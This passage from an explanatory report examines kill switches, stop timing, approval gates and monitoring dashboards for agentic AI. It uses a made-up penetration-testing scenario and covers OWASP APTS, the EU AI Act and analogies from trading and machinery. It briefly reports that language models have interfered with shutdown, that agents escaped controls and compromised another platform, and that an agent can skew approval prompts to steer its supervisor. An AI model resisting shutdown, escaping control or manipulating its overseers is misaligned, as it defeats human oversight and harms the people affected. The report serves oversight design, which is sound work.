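*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes having a separate controller enforce the pause. While a person's decision is pending, the controller blocks all changes to the records and tasks it governs, and the agent cannot opt out. The person can approve the action, approve it with constraints, redirect the agent, terminate the session or defer the decision. If nobody answers in time, the controller applies a response that the organisation configured in advance. The proposal is an individual internet draft, not an adopted standard. The pause also cannot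 stop an action already sent to another company's server.

### When an abrupt stop does more harm

To prove that a machine has a security weakness, an agent might add a test account, log in with it and then delete it. If the operator kills the agent before the deletion, the account remains and an attacker could use it to get in. A database can usually undo an unfinished transaction when the connection breaks, but it cannot undo changes the agent made on other machines.

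The choice depends on what else the agent is doing while it deletes the account. If the deletion takes 3 seconds and the agent is otherwise harmless, the operator should let it finish. But Agent 6 is reading customer records and would make 6 more reads in those 3 seconds, so the operator should block it at once and clean up afterwards. The firm can make the clean-up easier by having the harness add each temporary account to a list before creating it. A separate program can then delete the account even if the agent is no longer running.

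An operator often cannot tell which case applies. A reasonable default is to request a stop first, then force it after a short deadline. OWASP's penetration-testing standard has a two-phase kill switch, and machinery standards distinguish controlled stops from immediate ones.

### One run, one agent or the whole fleet

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, compares ways to stop an AI system at levels from software and networks to chips and data centres. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A broader stop may cause more collateral damage. The person who controls the switch may not work for the organisation that built the AI system, so somebody has to know in advance whom to call.

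The security firm can end agent 6's current task, halt every test for every client, or do anything in between. A fault in one prompt may justify ending only that task. If the scope filter that all clients share has failed, the firm should pause the whole fleet. Stackwell warns against having only one switch that stops everything, because people will hesitate to use it.

When agents share resources, it may be impossible to force one to stop without affecting the others. In Anthropic's hosted service, agents in the same session have separate conversations but share a container, files and stored credentials, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*. An interrupt can target one agent, but killing the container or revoking a shared credential affects the others too. A firm that wants to be able to force one agent to stop while the rest continue should give each agent its own container and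 credentials.

A fleet-wide stop may miss some machines. ClawForge's *Kill switches for AI assistants*, a vendor's blog post, argues that the command must also apply to computers that are offline or only partly connected. The vendor has an interest in selling central control, but the problem is real. One solution is a lease, a permission that expires unless the control server renews it. With a 30-second lease, the operator stops the fleet by refusing renewals, and a disconnected agent halts within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent must enforce the expiry. A control server failure also halts every agent, so an expired lease, like a missing heartbeat, should trigger only a pause.

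### Who may restart an agent

Automatic recovery can undo a stop. Depending on the settings, Kubernetes restarts a container after its process ends, with delays that begin at 10 seconds and double up to a default maximum of 5 minutes. If an operator deletes the pod, the software that maintains a set number of copies can create a replacement. The stop command therefore has to change the agent's intended state to "stopped" and keep it there until an authorised person changes it back.

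Stopping should need less authority than restarting, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. Stackwell recommends naming a person who can stop each workflow without asking a committee. The same post's checklist for returning to service includes understanding the cause well enough to act on it and having a fix or containment in place. At the shop, the operator on duty could resume a paused test after checking the scope. After a termination for leaked records, a second person at the firm and the shop itself should both agree to the restart. The agents' credentials should not allow them to start new runs.

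### Confirming that the agent has stopped

The system that stops the agent and the display that confirms the stop should both work without the agent's help. Ordinary faults alone justify this, since a program stuck in a loop may not read a stop flag or report its condition correctly. Researchers have also found that language models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down.

Status labels from the surrounding service can also be misleading. In *Unexpected behavior in background responses API*, a user of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service reported cancelling a background job within a second of starting it. The status changed to "cancelled", but a few minutes later the same check returned "completed" and the full response. This is a single report, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

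OpenAI warns developers that an idle session or a closed event stream does not by itself show success. The company's example program stops listening once the main agent's turn ends in cancellation, so a dashboard built on it could miss later activity by sub-agents. OpenAI removes a deleted session from its API, but physical clean-up may continue after that. Anthropic says that closing the Claude Code screen that lists several agents leaves them running.

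A better display would combine evidence from outside the agent. Ten seconds or so after the command at 03:20:36, the shop's operator might see these invented readings:

| Check | Reading at 03:20:47 |
|---|---|
| Agent process, from the operating system | Ended at 03:20:38 |
| Last request to a client machine, from the network filter | 03:20:41 |
| Credentials, from the issuer | Revoked at 03:20:40, but one token remains valid until 04:00 |
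| Sub-agents and jobs, from the control server | 0 running, 2 jobs frozen |

The network filter recorded a request 3 seconds after the agent's process ended, so something else, such as a background script, must have sent it. A dashboard that checked only the process would have shown the agent as stopped too early. The operator should keep the network block in place at least until the last token expires.

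### Whether kill switches contain incidents

Some critics argue that a kill switch comes too late because the effects have already spread beyond the agent by the time it is used. The opinion article *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) summarizes its position as "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." *License to Kill*, by the market-research firm ABI Research, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It argues that revoking access failed because the agents were not also contained, and that OpenAI responded late because no internal monitoring had detected the attempted breaches.

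Speed matters most in a stop command. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) calls a stop "containment theater" if it takes longer than the harm it is supposed to prevent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revised procedure requires responders to pause a flagged agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That can still be too slow, because an agent taking 2 actions a second would take 3,600 in that time.

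Suppose the shop's database holds 10,000 customer records. If each of agent 6's reads returns one record, a stop after 41 seconds limits the leak to 83 records, counting the first read. Without a stop, the agent would copy the whole table in about 83 minutes. If each read returns 1,000 records, the agent copies the table in ten reads, which take under 5 seconds. The kill switch can't protect any of the records in that case, because the agent finishes before its first read appears on the operator's screen.

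If narrower permissions let the database account behind web server 12 retrieve only one customer's record at a time, the data leaks slowly enough for the operator to act. The critics are right that a kill switch alone may fail to contain any of the damage, but it can prevent most of it when permissions limit what each action can do.

An agent is harder to stop once it has spread to other systems. If agent 6 has used stolen passwords to start programs on machines outside the test, killing its container leaves those programs running. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that escapes without its operator's knowledge will require both broader stops and more coordination. Blocking outgoing connections from the start is more reliable than tracing copies of the agent afterwards.

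Rollback, which restores data to an earlier state, can repair some damage that occurred before the stop. The Daily Perspective's *When AI agents go rogue, vendors race to build the kill switch* (2026) reported that the software companies Cohesity, ServiceNow and Datadog had partnered on a system to detect anomalies and restore corrupted data automatically. Vendors of recovery software profit when customers conclude that stopping an agent is not enough, but they are right about a deleted order table, which the shop can restore if it has a recent backup. A backup cannot retrieve customer records that somebody else has copied. The shop also needs to confirm that the agent has stopped before restoring anything, because a running agent can damage the restored table again.

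## What standards and laws for AI agents require an operator to see and do

The delays in the shop's example were invented. For limits on real delays in penetration-testing agents, the most detailed source is OWASP's Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS). Its 173 requirements, grouped into eight domains, cover how an autonomous system stays within bounds while it looks for weaknesses, not how it finds them. The domains that matter most to an operator are scope enforcement (26 requirements), safety controls (20), human oversight (19) and graduated autonomy (28). The other four cover logging, resistance to manipulation, suppliers and reporting.

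OWASP lists 0.1.0 as the latest version of APTS and classes the project as an "incubator", its label for early work. The Cloud Security Alliance, which is involved in a separate standard for judging the results of autonomous tests, has published a description of APTS as an early-stage draft. APTS is voluntary unless a client writes it into a contract. There is no certification body, fee or compulsory audit, and a vendor may assess its own product. OWASP provides a format for citing requirements in contracts, so the shop could require a kill switch by citing "APTS-v0.1.0-SC-009".

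### What each tier demands

The requirements fall into three cumulative tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, and OWASP summarises a platform that meets them as one that will not test outside its scope, can be stopped immediately and leaves an audit trail. Tier 2 adds 85, mostly to make the system's work transparent and let outsiders verify its findings. Tier 3 adds 16 for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous systems. Within a tier, requirements marked MUST are obligatory and those marked SHOULD are recommended.

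OWASP's machine-readable list gives the tier and strength of each. The right-hand column below applies them to the shop's test:

| Requirement | Tier | Strength | Where it would matter in the shop's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HO-002: real-time monitoring and intervention | 1 | MUST | The operator follows agent 6 and can step in |
| HO-015: real-time activity monitoring, with notification through several channels | 1 | MUST | An alert reaches the operator's phone as well as the screen |
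| HO-003: decision timeout and safe default | 1 | MUST | Nobody answers a request for consent |
| HO-006: pause with state preserved | 1 | MUST | The scope filter goes silent at 02:14 |
| HO-007: redirect during a test | 1 | MUST | The shop withdraws a machine at 03:00 |
| HO-008: immediate kill switch with state dump | 1 | MUST | Customer records appear in the trace at 03:20 |
| HO-009: kill-switch authority for several operators, and handoff | 2 | MUST | One operator relieves another in the middle of the night |
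| SC-017: external watchdog | 2 | MUST | The whole platform stops responding |
| HO-016: reducing alert fatigue | 2 | SHOULD | Forty copies of the same warning arrive at once |

Tier 1 includes pause, redirect and terminate controls, but some commercial products offer only some of the three.

Some protections that the shop would probably take for granted are not required until Tier 2. A Tier 1 platform needs a kill switch, but not an external watchdog to detect that the platform has failed. "Production Database Safeguards" is also a Tier 2 requirement. Tier 1 does require lists of forbidden systems and a scope check before each action, so the production database would have some protection, but an address list would not catch agent 6 reaching it through web server 12. A client with live customer data should ask for Tier 2.

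HO-002 and HO-015 both call for "real-time" monitoring. That could ordinarily mean a screen that is one second or fifteen seconds behind, so the shop's contract should give the visibility latency in seconds.

### Four levels of autonomy

A platform's tier describes its safeguards. APTS separately grades how much the agent may do without asking, from L1 (assisted) to L4 (autonomous). The unsigned blog post *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* explains the levels. At L1, the tool carries out one technique a person has chosen, then stops. At L2, it can chain several techniques within one phase, but needs permission to move from scouting a system to attacking it. At L3, it can run a whole attack by itself within boundaries a person approved beforehand, and it alerts someone when it reaches a boundary. At L4, it runs campaigns against many targets, finds new ones and changes its own strategy, while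 a person reviews weekly summaries.

The shop's nine agents work at L3. The person made the main decision before 22:00, when the firm and the shop agreed on forty machines and a time window, and the operator handles exceptions for the rest of the night. At L3 the operator needs to see how close each agent is to a boundary and whether the mechanism enforcing that boundary still works, whereas an L2 dashboard would mostly show pending approvals.

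L4 fits awkwardly with the rest of the standard. Real-time monitoring is a Tier 1 MUST, and Tier 3 includes everything in Tier 1, so an L4 platform must still offer it. But if the operator's routine is to read a weekly summary, nobody may be watching the live display. The post raises a related problem, which is that APTS requires a scope the agent cannot alter, while an L4 system is supposed to discover and include new targets. The client could reconcile these requirements by approving a rule in advance, such as "any machine in this address range", which the agent can apply but not edit. But that leaves out machines the client didn't know it had, which are the ones an L4 system would be most useful for discovering.

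The levels also seem to assume that a single agent makes the decisions. According to the post, a team of agents might mix levels, with a scouting agent at L1 passing its results to an attacking agent at L3. If the scouting agent wrongly reports that a machine is in scope, the attacking agent may rely on that report and attack it. The display would have to show each agent's level, and the scope filter would have to check the final request regardless of what any agent had reported about the target.

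### The two phases of the kill switch

OWASP's *Safety Controls*, an implementation guide that accompanies the standard, divides the kill switch into two phases. In Phase 1 (5 seconds), the platform stops all new actions but lets requests in progress finish. In Phase 2 (60 seconds), it forcibly closes every connection and cleans up. It is unclear whether the 60 seconds run from the command or from the end of Phase 1, so the outer limit is either 60 or 65 seconds. The guide describes its values as suggested starting points, and the requirements override it wherever they differ. A contract is safer if it specifies the time limits and when they start.

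The two figures correspond to different meanings of "stopped". In the shop's example, the stop latency was 5 seconds, just within Phase 1, so the total of 82 further reads would not change. That total assumed many small reads. Suppose instead that agent 6 sent a single query for the whole customer table one second before the command, and the database returns 200 records a second. All 10,000 records would arrive in 50 seconds. Phase 1 permits the query to finish, and Phase 2 would cut it off only at 60 seconds, so the platform would meet both limits even though the agent had read the entire table.

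A kill switch that waits for requests in progress to finish is therefore closer to a fast pause at first. That is a good choice for most reasons to stop a test, but for a data leak the operator needs a command that closes connections immediately. The dashboard could offer both, or the platform could choose between them automatically when the alert concerns a forbidden system.

According to the guide, when somebody presses the switch, the platform should also preserve evidence, begin to undo reversible changes, log who or what triggered the stop, save a dump of its state and notify people through every configured channel. These jobs run in parallel and must not depend on one another, so the agents still halt on time if the log server is down. This matters because developers commonly build such features as a sequence of steps, in which one failure blocks the steps after it.

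Running the undo in parallel could leave a test account on the client's machine, though. If Phase 1 lets a request finish and that request creates a test account, the rollback program may already have checked for test accounts and found none. A second rollback pass after Phase 2 would catch the account but make the clean-up slower.

One common pitfall OWASP lists is having no way to verify afterwards that the kill switch worked. It recommends a drill before each engagement. Under OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist*, a buyer can request the record of that drill.

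### Watchdogs and automatic halts

The external watchdog detects when the platform that feeds the operator's dashboard has failed, which the dashboard itself can't report. It is a program on separate infrastructure that periodically checks the platform's health status. In OWASP's example, if the watchdog can't reach the platform for 5 minutes, it texts or pages the incident commander and the customer. The guide warns against putting the watchdog on the same network as the platform, because one fault could disable both.

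A 5-minute watchdog is much slower than the 6-second heartbeat alarm in the shop's example. At 30 requests a second, the agents could send 9,000 requests before anybody received the watchdog's message, and the message wouldn't stop them. The heartbeat check on the scope filter should therefore pause the agents within seconds, with the watchdog as a backstop in case the heartbeat, the alarm and the screen all fail together. At FirstEnergy in 2003, where the alarm software failed unnoticed, even a 5-minute watchdog would have been a large improvement.

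The guide also recommends watching the client's machines for signs of harm. It suggests a health check every 30 seconds for critical systems, every 60 seconds for ordinary production systems and every 5 minutes for the rest. One failed check, or a response that takes more than twice as long as normal, triggers escalation to a person. After five failed checks in a row, the platform terminates the test automatically.

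The speed of automatic termination depends on the check interval. Suppose the test crashes web server 12, an ordinary production system. The first failed check comes within 60 seconds and the fifth comes four minutes later, so termination takes 4 to 5 minutes. It takes 2 to 2.5 minutes for a critical system and 20 to 25 for a machine that isn't in production. The operator can act sooner than that if the first alert got through.

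Other suggested triggers, which work independently of these checks, include an error rate above 10% for 60 seconds, memory exhaustion on the target, and the agent gaining higher privileges outside its scope. The last is the most useful for agent 6 because it detects a forbidden act even without visible damage. None of them would obviously catch an agent reading customer records, which produces no errors and uses little memory.

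Rate limits reduce the harm an agent can do during all of these delays. The guide suggests limits of up to 100 requests a second to a single machine for low-impact actions and 10 for critical ones. At those rates, an agent could send at most 500 low-impact requests or 50 critical ones to a machine during the 5 seconds of Phase 1.

The guide's entry on sandboxes may be its most useful for showing safety control status on the dashboard. A sandbox is an enforced boundary around the agent's program that limits the files and network addresses it can reach. OWASP recommends logging every blocked attempt to cross this boundary and sending the record to the incident queue. It warns against treating an agent's refusal to attempt a forbidden action as evidence that the sandbox works, since a refusal doesn't test the boundary. A display that shows "0 escapes" should also show when somebody last tested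 the sandbox.

The guide's suggested schedule is hard to reconcile with this. It lists the kill switch and an external list of permitted tools as essential before the first engagement, but allows the watchdog and the sandbox to come "within first 3 engagements". A firm that followed the schedule could attack its first clients' networks without a watchdog or a sandbox. OWASP itself says the rest of the sandbox depends on restricting outgoing connections, which is a good reason to have that restriction from the first engagement.

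### Approvals that nobody answers

HO-003 covers approval gates that get no response, and its title includes the phrase "default-safe behavior". Under OWASP's evidence checklist, reviewers check that actions needing approval pause instead of continuing silently, so the agent waits if the operator is away.

The *Safety Controls* guide sorts actions by possible impact. Low-impact actions run automatically. Medium-impact actions need ordinary approval, with a suggested window of 15 minutes, and high-impact actions need approval from someone more senior within 30 minutes. For critical actions, a senior person must approve and an operator must also confirm live, so that neither can consent in advance and then leave.

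These windows can be much longer than any in the stopping-time calculation because the action hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged agents lets the agent keep running by default, so a wait that would be cautious while an action is on hold is risky under that rule.

Long waits still use up time in a test that must end at 06:00. The guide suggests reserving the last 20% of an engagement for clean-up. In the shop's eight-hour window, clean-up would start at 04:24, so a high-impact request made at 04:00 could expire after the attacks should have stopped. The 02:14 screen showed 3 hours 46 minutes until the window closed. It would have been more useful to show the operator the 2 hours 10 minutes left until the attacks should stop.

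### When the agent words the question

At an approval gate, a language model may write the question that the operator answers. *Disclosure and Mitigation of AI Influence on Operator Decisions* (jorgeraad, 2026) proposed an addition to APTS to address this problem. jorgeraad, a software engineer at Pensar, which develops an open-source attack agent, notes that a model can affect how a finding sounds, which options appear, how they are worded and which one is already selected. The agent can therefore influence its own supervisor, even without any intent to deceive, whereas in the usual kind of manipulation a hostile website deceives the agent.

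Suppose agent 6 requests approval to write test data through the form on web server 12. The prompt reads "Confirm critical weakness to protect customers", with a large highlighted button marked "Proceed" and small grey text marked "skip". A tired operator clicks "Proceed". The log accurately records the approval, but an investigator reading it would not learn that the prompt left out the risk to the production database, or that it made the safer choice, "skip", hard to see.

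OWASP accepted the proposal on 1 May 2026 as an advisory practice called HO-A02. It has four parts, in order of rising cost:

1. Record whether the operator actively chose a response or merely clicked through the default.
2. Log which model and which instructions produced the text the operator saw.
3. Record the full set of options, including any that the software filtered out before showing the prompt.
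4. For high-impact decisions, preselect nothing and make "deny" and "abort" as prominent as "approve". Consider shuffling the order, and requiring a typed confirmation in the most severe cases.

The first three mostly help an investigator afterwards, and only the fourth changes what the operator sees at the moment of decision. The full option set is the most revealing of the first three because it shows whether the software dropped "stop and ask the client" from the model's options.

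jorgeraad cites established findings on default options and ordering effects but no experiment with penetration testers, so the size of the benefit in this setting is unknown. The typed confirmation costs a few seconds, which is acceptable at a gate where the agent is waiting. It would be a mistake to apply the same treatment to the kill switch. An operator who needs to stop a leak should find that button in the same place every time, and should not have to type anything.

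Advisory practices don't count towards any tier, so a vendor can claim full conformance without implementing HO-A02. OWASP has marked it as a candidate for version 0.2.0, where it might become a formal requirement.

### Who wrote the standard

The most serious criticism of APTS, also from *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?*, is that every project lead, technical reviewer and named contributor at publication worked for Astra Security, which sells an autonomous penetration-testing platform. The post compares the standard to a vendor's white paper under OWASP's name. If the hardest requirements happen to match features that Astra already has, the standard could keep smaller competitors out. The post doesn't allege that anyone intended this, and recommends treating APTS as "a strong first draft from a biased source".

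Astra uses APTS in its marketing. It worked with people who wrote the standard to produce a guide to choosing between vendors of such tools, and it is one of those vendors.

The reply is that anyone can propose changes to the text. OWASP invites outside contributions and accepted HO-A02, a rule about AI influence, from someone at a different company. He disclosed that he had drafted it with AI assistance and then reviewed it. OWASP now lists 14 contributors. Open contribution reduces the risk of a self-serving standard but doesn't remove it, because the people whom the post criticises still decide what goes in. One of the two project leads reviewed and merged HO-A02.

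The post is unreliable on some details. It calls manipulation resistance the longest domain, with 23 requirements, but scope enforcement and graduated autonomy both have more. Its criticism of vague thresholds is stronger. APTS requires platforms to flag text that looks like hidden instructions but, as the post points out, sets no acceptable false-alarm rate, so a vendor can comply while raising so many flags that operators ignore them. The requirement on alert fatigue would be the natural remedy, but it is only a recommendation (a SHOULD).

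The conflict of interest matters more for a specific time limit than for a rule that an agent must have a working kill switch. A vendor is unlikely to propose a limit that its own product can't meet, whereas the kill switch rule is hard to see as a commercial trick.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law, unlike APTS, and it covers far more than security testing. It requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

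- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

The stop must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". For a penetration test, a stop that also removes test accounts and closes open sessions would fit this wording better than one that only halts the agent.

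Dashboards are relevant mainly to monitoring. appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, an engineering guide to the Act, cites dashboard warnings as an example of how an overseer might detect unexpected behaviour. It adds that the system must keep the overseer informed, either through built-in features or instructions for use. A printed manual could therefore contain some of the information an operator would rather see on screen.

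The Act sets no time limit for showing an action or completing a stop. It requires measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, which suits a law that covers both exam-marking software and factory equipment. A maker therefore can't prove compliance just by meeting a particular stop time. The lack of a limit also doesn't justify a 10-minute stop when harm takes seconds, because a person can't oversee the system effectively with a stop that slow.

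The number of people required is also open. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. This definition doesn't limit how many agents one person can oversee. Article 14 is stricter for a narrow class of uses. When a system identifies people from biometric data at a distance, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

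Article 14 probably doesn't cover the shop's test. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of that infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, even though it acts more slowly and damages fewer machines.

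The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, partly because European standards bodies were late in delivering the supporting technical standards, which were due in 2025. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a maker that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. Without one, each maker has to work out for itself what effective oversight means.

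AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has filled part of the gap with a guide to measures for meeting Article 14. The guide is based on the text of 13 June 2024, so a company should take its deadline from the current consolidated version of the Act.

### Singapore, Australia and the international specification

Singapore published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, make particular people accountable, test agents before release and monitor them afterwards, and give users the information they need. Much like APTS, it recommends approval checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. This advice sets no limit on how old the data on the screen may be, so the shop's firm would have to decide that for itself.

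Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption, from October 2025, is also voluntary but more general. It names six practices for organisations that use AI, the last of which is to maintain human control. It helps establish that somebody must be able to intervene, but it gives engineers few criteria for testing a kill switch.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification published in 2024, covers controllability, the property of an AI system that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how it works. That person or agent must be able to observe the system's current state and move it to another, such as from running to paused. The specification also covers the process and cost of transferring control, uncertainty during the transfer, and ways to verify that control works.

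The shop's operator faces this transfer cost when taking over from agent 6 at 03:20. They inherit a half-finished attack and open sessions on several machines without having seen how these came about. They can press the button in a second, but need longer before they can make sensible decisions about the client's network. A dashboard that shows open sessions and unfinished changes shortens that time.

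### The rules side by side

| Source | Binding? | Active tasks | Scope | Safety control status | Visibility latency | Stop latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, APTS and its guide | Only by contract | Real-time activity monitoring | Check before each action; continuous monitoring of boundaries | Outside watchdog, with an alert after 5 minutes of silence | "Real-time" | 5 s to cease new actions, 60 s to close connections |
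| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties apply | Ability to monitor operation | Understanding of capacities and limits | Detection of malfunctions | No figure | Stop to a safe state; no figure |
| Singapore's framework | No | Monitoring after release | Advance limits on tools and data | Testing and monitoring | No figure | No figure |
| Australia's guidance | No | General monitoring | General risk management | General testing | No figure | No figure |
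| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Only by contract | Observable state | No separate rule | Verification of control | Part of observability | Part of the cost of transferring control |

The binding rule has no seconds in it, and the seconds come from a guide that binds nobody. That is partly sensible, because a legislature can't know how fast every future system will act. But it leaves the shop with no outside authority for its most important numbers. (Regulators of trading and machinery have set time limits for much longer.)

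The presence of a number in a written requirement also doesn't show that it is right. OWASP's guide cites no experiments or incident records to support its 5 seconds, 60 seconds or 5 minutes. It recommends that firms document the figures they choose for several other values, including rate limits and the intervals between health checks, along with their reasons. That is good advice for these three times too. The shop can check whether its agent could take more further actions in 5 seconds than the shop could tolerate.

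The guide's rule for accumulated risk shows how unsettled such figures can be. Each risky action adds points to a score, older points count for less, and the platform halts when the score passes a threshold. One passage suggests, as an example, giving half weight to anything more than 5 minutes old. The formula further down is:

*current risk = base risk × e^(−λt)*

Here t is the number of hours since the action, and λ sets how fast the risk fades. With the recommended λ of 0.1, an action keeps 99% of its weight after 5 minutes and half after almost 7 hours.

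Suppose the halt threshold is 100 points and an agent takes one risky action, worth 1 point, every 10 seconds. Under the guide's formula, the platform halts the agent after about 17 minutes. If points count half once they are 5 minutes old, as the same entry in the guide also suggests, the halt comes after about 28 minutes, and the agent takes roughly 70 more risky actions.

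## Time limits in trading, machinery, aviation and process control

EU law sets a time limit for alerts in algorithmic trading, where a program decides the price, size or timing of orders on a financial market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to monitor this activity in real time whenever they are sending orders. The monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

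The time limit applies only until the alert appears. After that, the firm must act "as soon as possible". The shop's dashboard has a 5-second display delay, so it would only just comply if it could raise an alert that quickly. Its operator would still need 26 seconds in all to stop agent 6.

A companion regulation for trading venues, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, explains the five-second limit. To be effective, alerts should come as close to instantly as technology allows, and "therefore within no more than five seconds". The limit is a judgement about what monitoring systems could do, and nobody seems to have derived it from the damage a faulty program can cause in five seconds. A program sending 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 within that limit.

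Trading firms also have a much slower limit for alerts about possible market manipulation, which may wait until the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if the process involves manual work. Manipulation often shows up only when somebody compares many trades, so alerts within five seconds would mostly be noise. The shop could likewise send an alert within seconds of any contact with the production database and hold alerts about odd patterns in the findings until the next morning.

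### Who watches a trading algorithm

The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function independent of that trader must both monitor it in real time. The risk control function can be an outside company. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, says that the head of a trading desk does not count as independent of the desk's traders. An IT department doesn't qualify either, because it lacks the power and the tools to challenge a trader.

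The rule addresses a conflict of interest that a better screen can't fix. A trader has a reason to delay stopping a profitable algorithm, because stopping it loses money. The shop's operator has a similar reason to wait, because their firm promised a finished test by morning. A second person at the shop, with the same alerts and their own stop button, would not have that reason. This requires another night shift, which is hard to justify for a small test but reasonable for one that could reach live customer data.

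Regulators and trading venues must also be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures. The shop's 03:00 phone call about the payment machine would have achieved nothing if nobody had been in the office to answer it.

### Cancelling orders and blocking them beforehand

The EU regulation's "kill functionality" is the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders, at any or all venues. It doesn't reverse completed trades. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders doesn't by itself stop the algorithm from sending new ones. The regulation has a separate requirement for shutting down an algorithm, under business continuity, and the firm must be able to do that without causing disorder in the market.

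Most of the protection comes earlier, from automatic limits on each order's price, value and volume and on the number of messages. A throttle also disables the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If the security firm set such a throttle at 50 test inputs per web form, agent 6 would halt after 50 even if the operator were asleep.

ESMA says firms must have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override alone, and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, and the trader may override it, preferably by re-entering the order's details rather than clicking a button.

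Trading software routinely breaks a large order into smaller ones, each of which may pass a size check that the whole order would fail. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each smaller order and the running total. An agent can get around a limit in the same way without intending to. If a filter allows at most 1,000 customer records per query, ten permitted queries can still copy the shop's whole table of 10,000. The filter therefore needs a nightly limit as well as a per-query limit.

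The briefing also covers rented algorithms, which a firm must have the "unconditional capacity" to monitor, suspend or terminate without the provider's consent or help. A security firm that rents a hosted agent should want the same capacity, and a button that only sends the vendor a request wouldn't provide it.

### The American rule without a number

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the US market access rule, requires brokers with access to an exchange to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look erroneous or appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive "immediate" reports of completed trades. The rule gives no figure in seconds and doesn't mention a kill switch. eCFR's *Title 17*, the continuously updated online code, still listed it in July 2026.

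*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, explains that the emphasis is on prevention because errors in automated processes can compound rapidly and spread between firms that trade with each other. A broker may rely on manual checks only when the whole trade is manual, such as when an order is taken by telephone and written on a paper ticket. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the checks must be automatic.

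The rule sets no time limit, but this matters less when the block acts before an order is sent, because there is no response time to regulate. The block still has to work, and even with the rule in force, Knight Capital's trading software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists faults that FINRA has found in such controls. Some firms set thresholds too loosely for their business or exempted certain types of order. Others raised a limit during the day without making sure it was later restored, or ran several separate controls and never added up the results. The report doesn't say how common each fault is, but all of them could occur in a penetration test. An operator might raise the request limit at midnight to finish a slow scan and forget about it, leaving less protection at 03:20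 than the contract promises. The dashboard should show each limit's current value next to its agreed one, and when any temporary change expires.

FINRA recommends checking that hard blocks trigger when an order crosses the threshold, and checking daily that clocks maintained by outside suppliers are within the permitted drift of 50 milliseconds. Clock drift also matters when confirming that an agent has stopped. At the shop, the survival of a script after agent 6 stopped was inferred from a network request logged 3 seconds after the agent's process ended. If the network filter's clock had been 4 seconds fast, the request would have come before the process ended and would not have been evidence of a surviving script.

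### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory machinery has had formal definitions of "stop" for decades. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, numbered 0 to 2. Two equipment makers describe them: Schneider Electric in *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* and wenglor in *Stop Category*. The right-hand column adds the closest command for an AI agent.

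| Category | What happens to the machine | Allowed as an emergency stop? | Closest command for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Yes | Cut the network connection and kill the process |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | Yes | Ask the agent to finish safely, then cut it off at a deadline |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | No | Pause, with logins and credentials still active |

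According to *Emergency stop considerations*, from a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL, the choice between a category 0 and a category 1 stop depends on a risk assessment of the machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, which can be less safe because a heavy blade without a brake can spin for a long time afterwards, while a motor that still has power can slow it down. In the *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, a category 1 stop uses the robot's own motors to halt the arm and removes their power after about 1 second.

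OWASP's two-phase kill switch resembles a category 1 stop, but a machine becomes less dangerous as soon as it starts braking, while a database query in progress doesn't slow down during Phase 1. A closer equivalent would immediately block everything except a short list of clean-up actions, such as deleting a test account, and then block those too.

A Category 2 stop is for changing operating modes, not for responding to danger, because a stopped machine that still has power can move again if something goes wrong. Similarly, a paused agent with live credentials could act again. A pause therefore suits the silent scope filter at 02:14, but the leak at 03:20 requires a control that revokes the agent's access.

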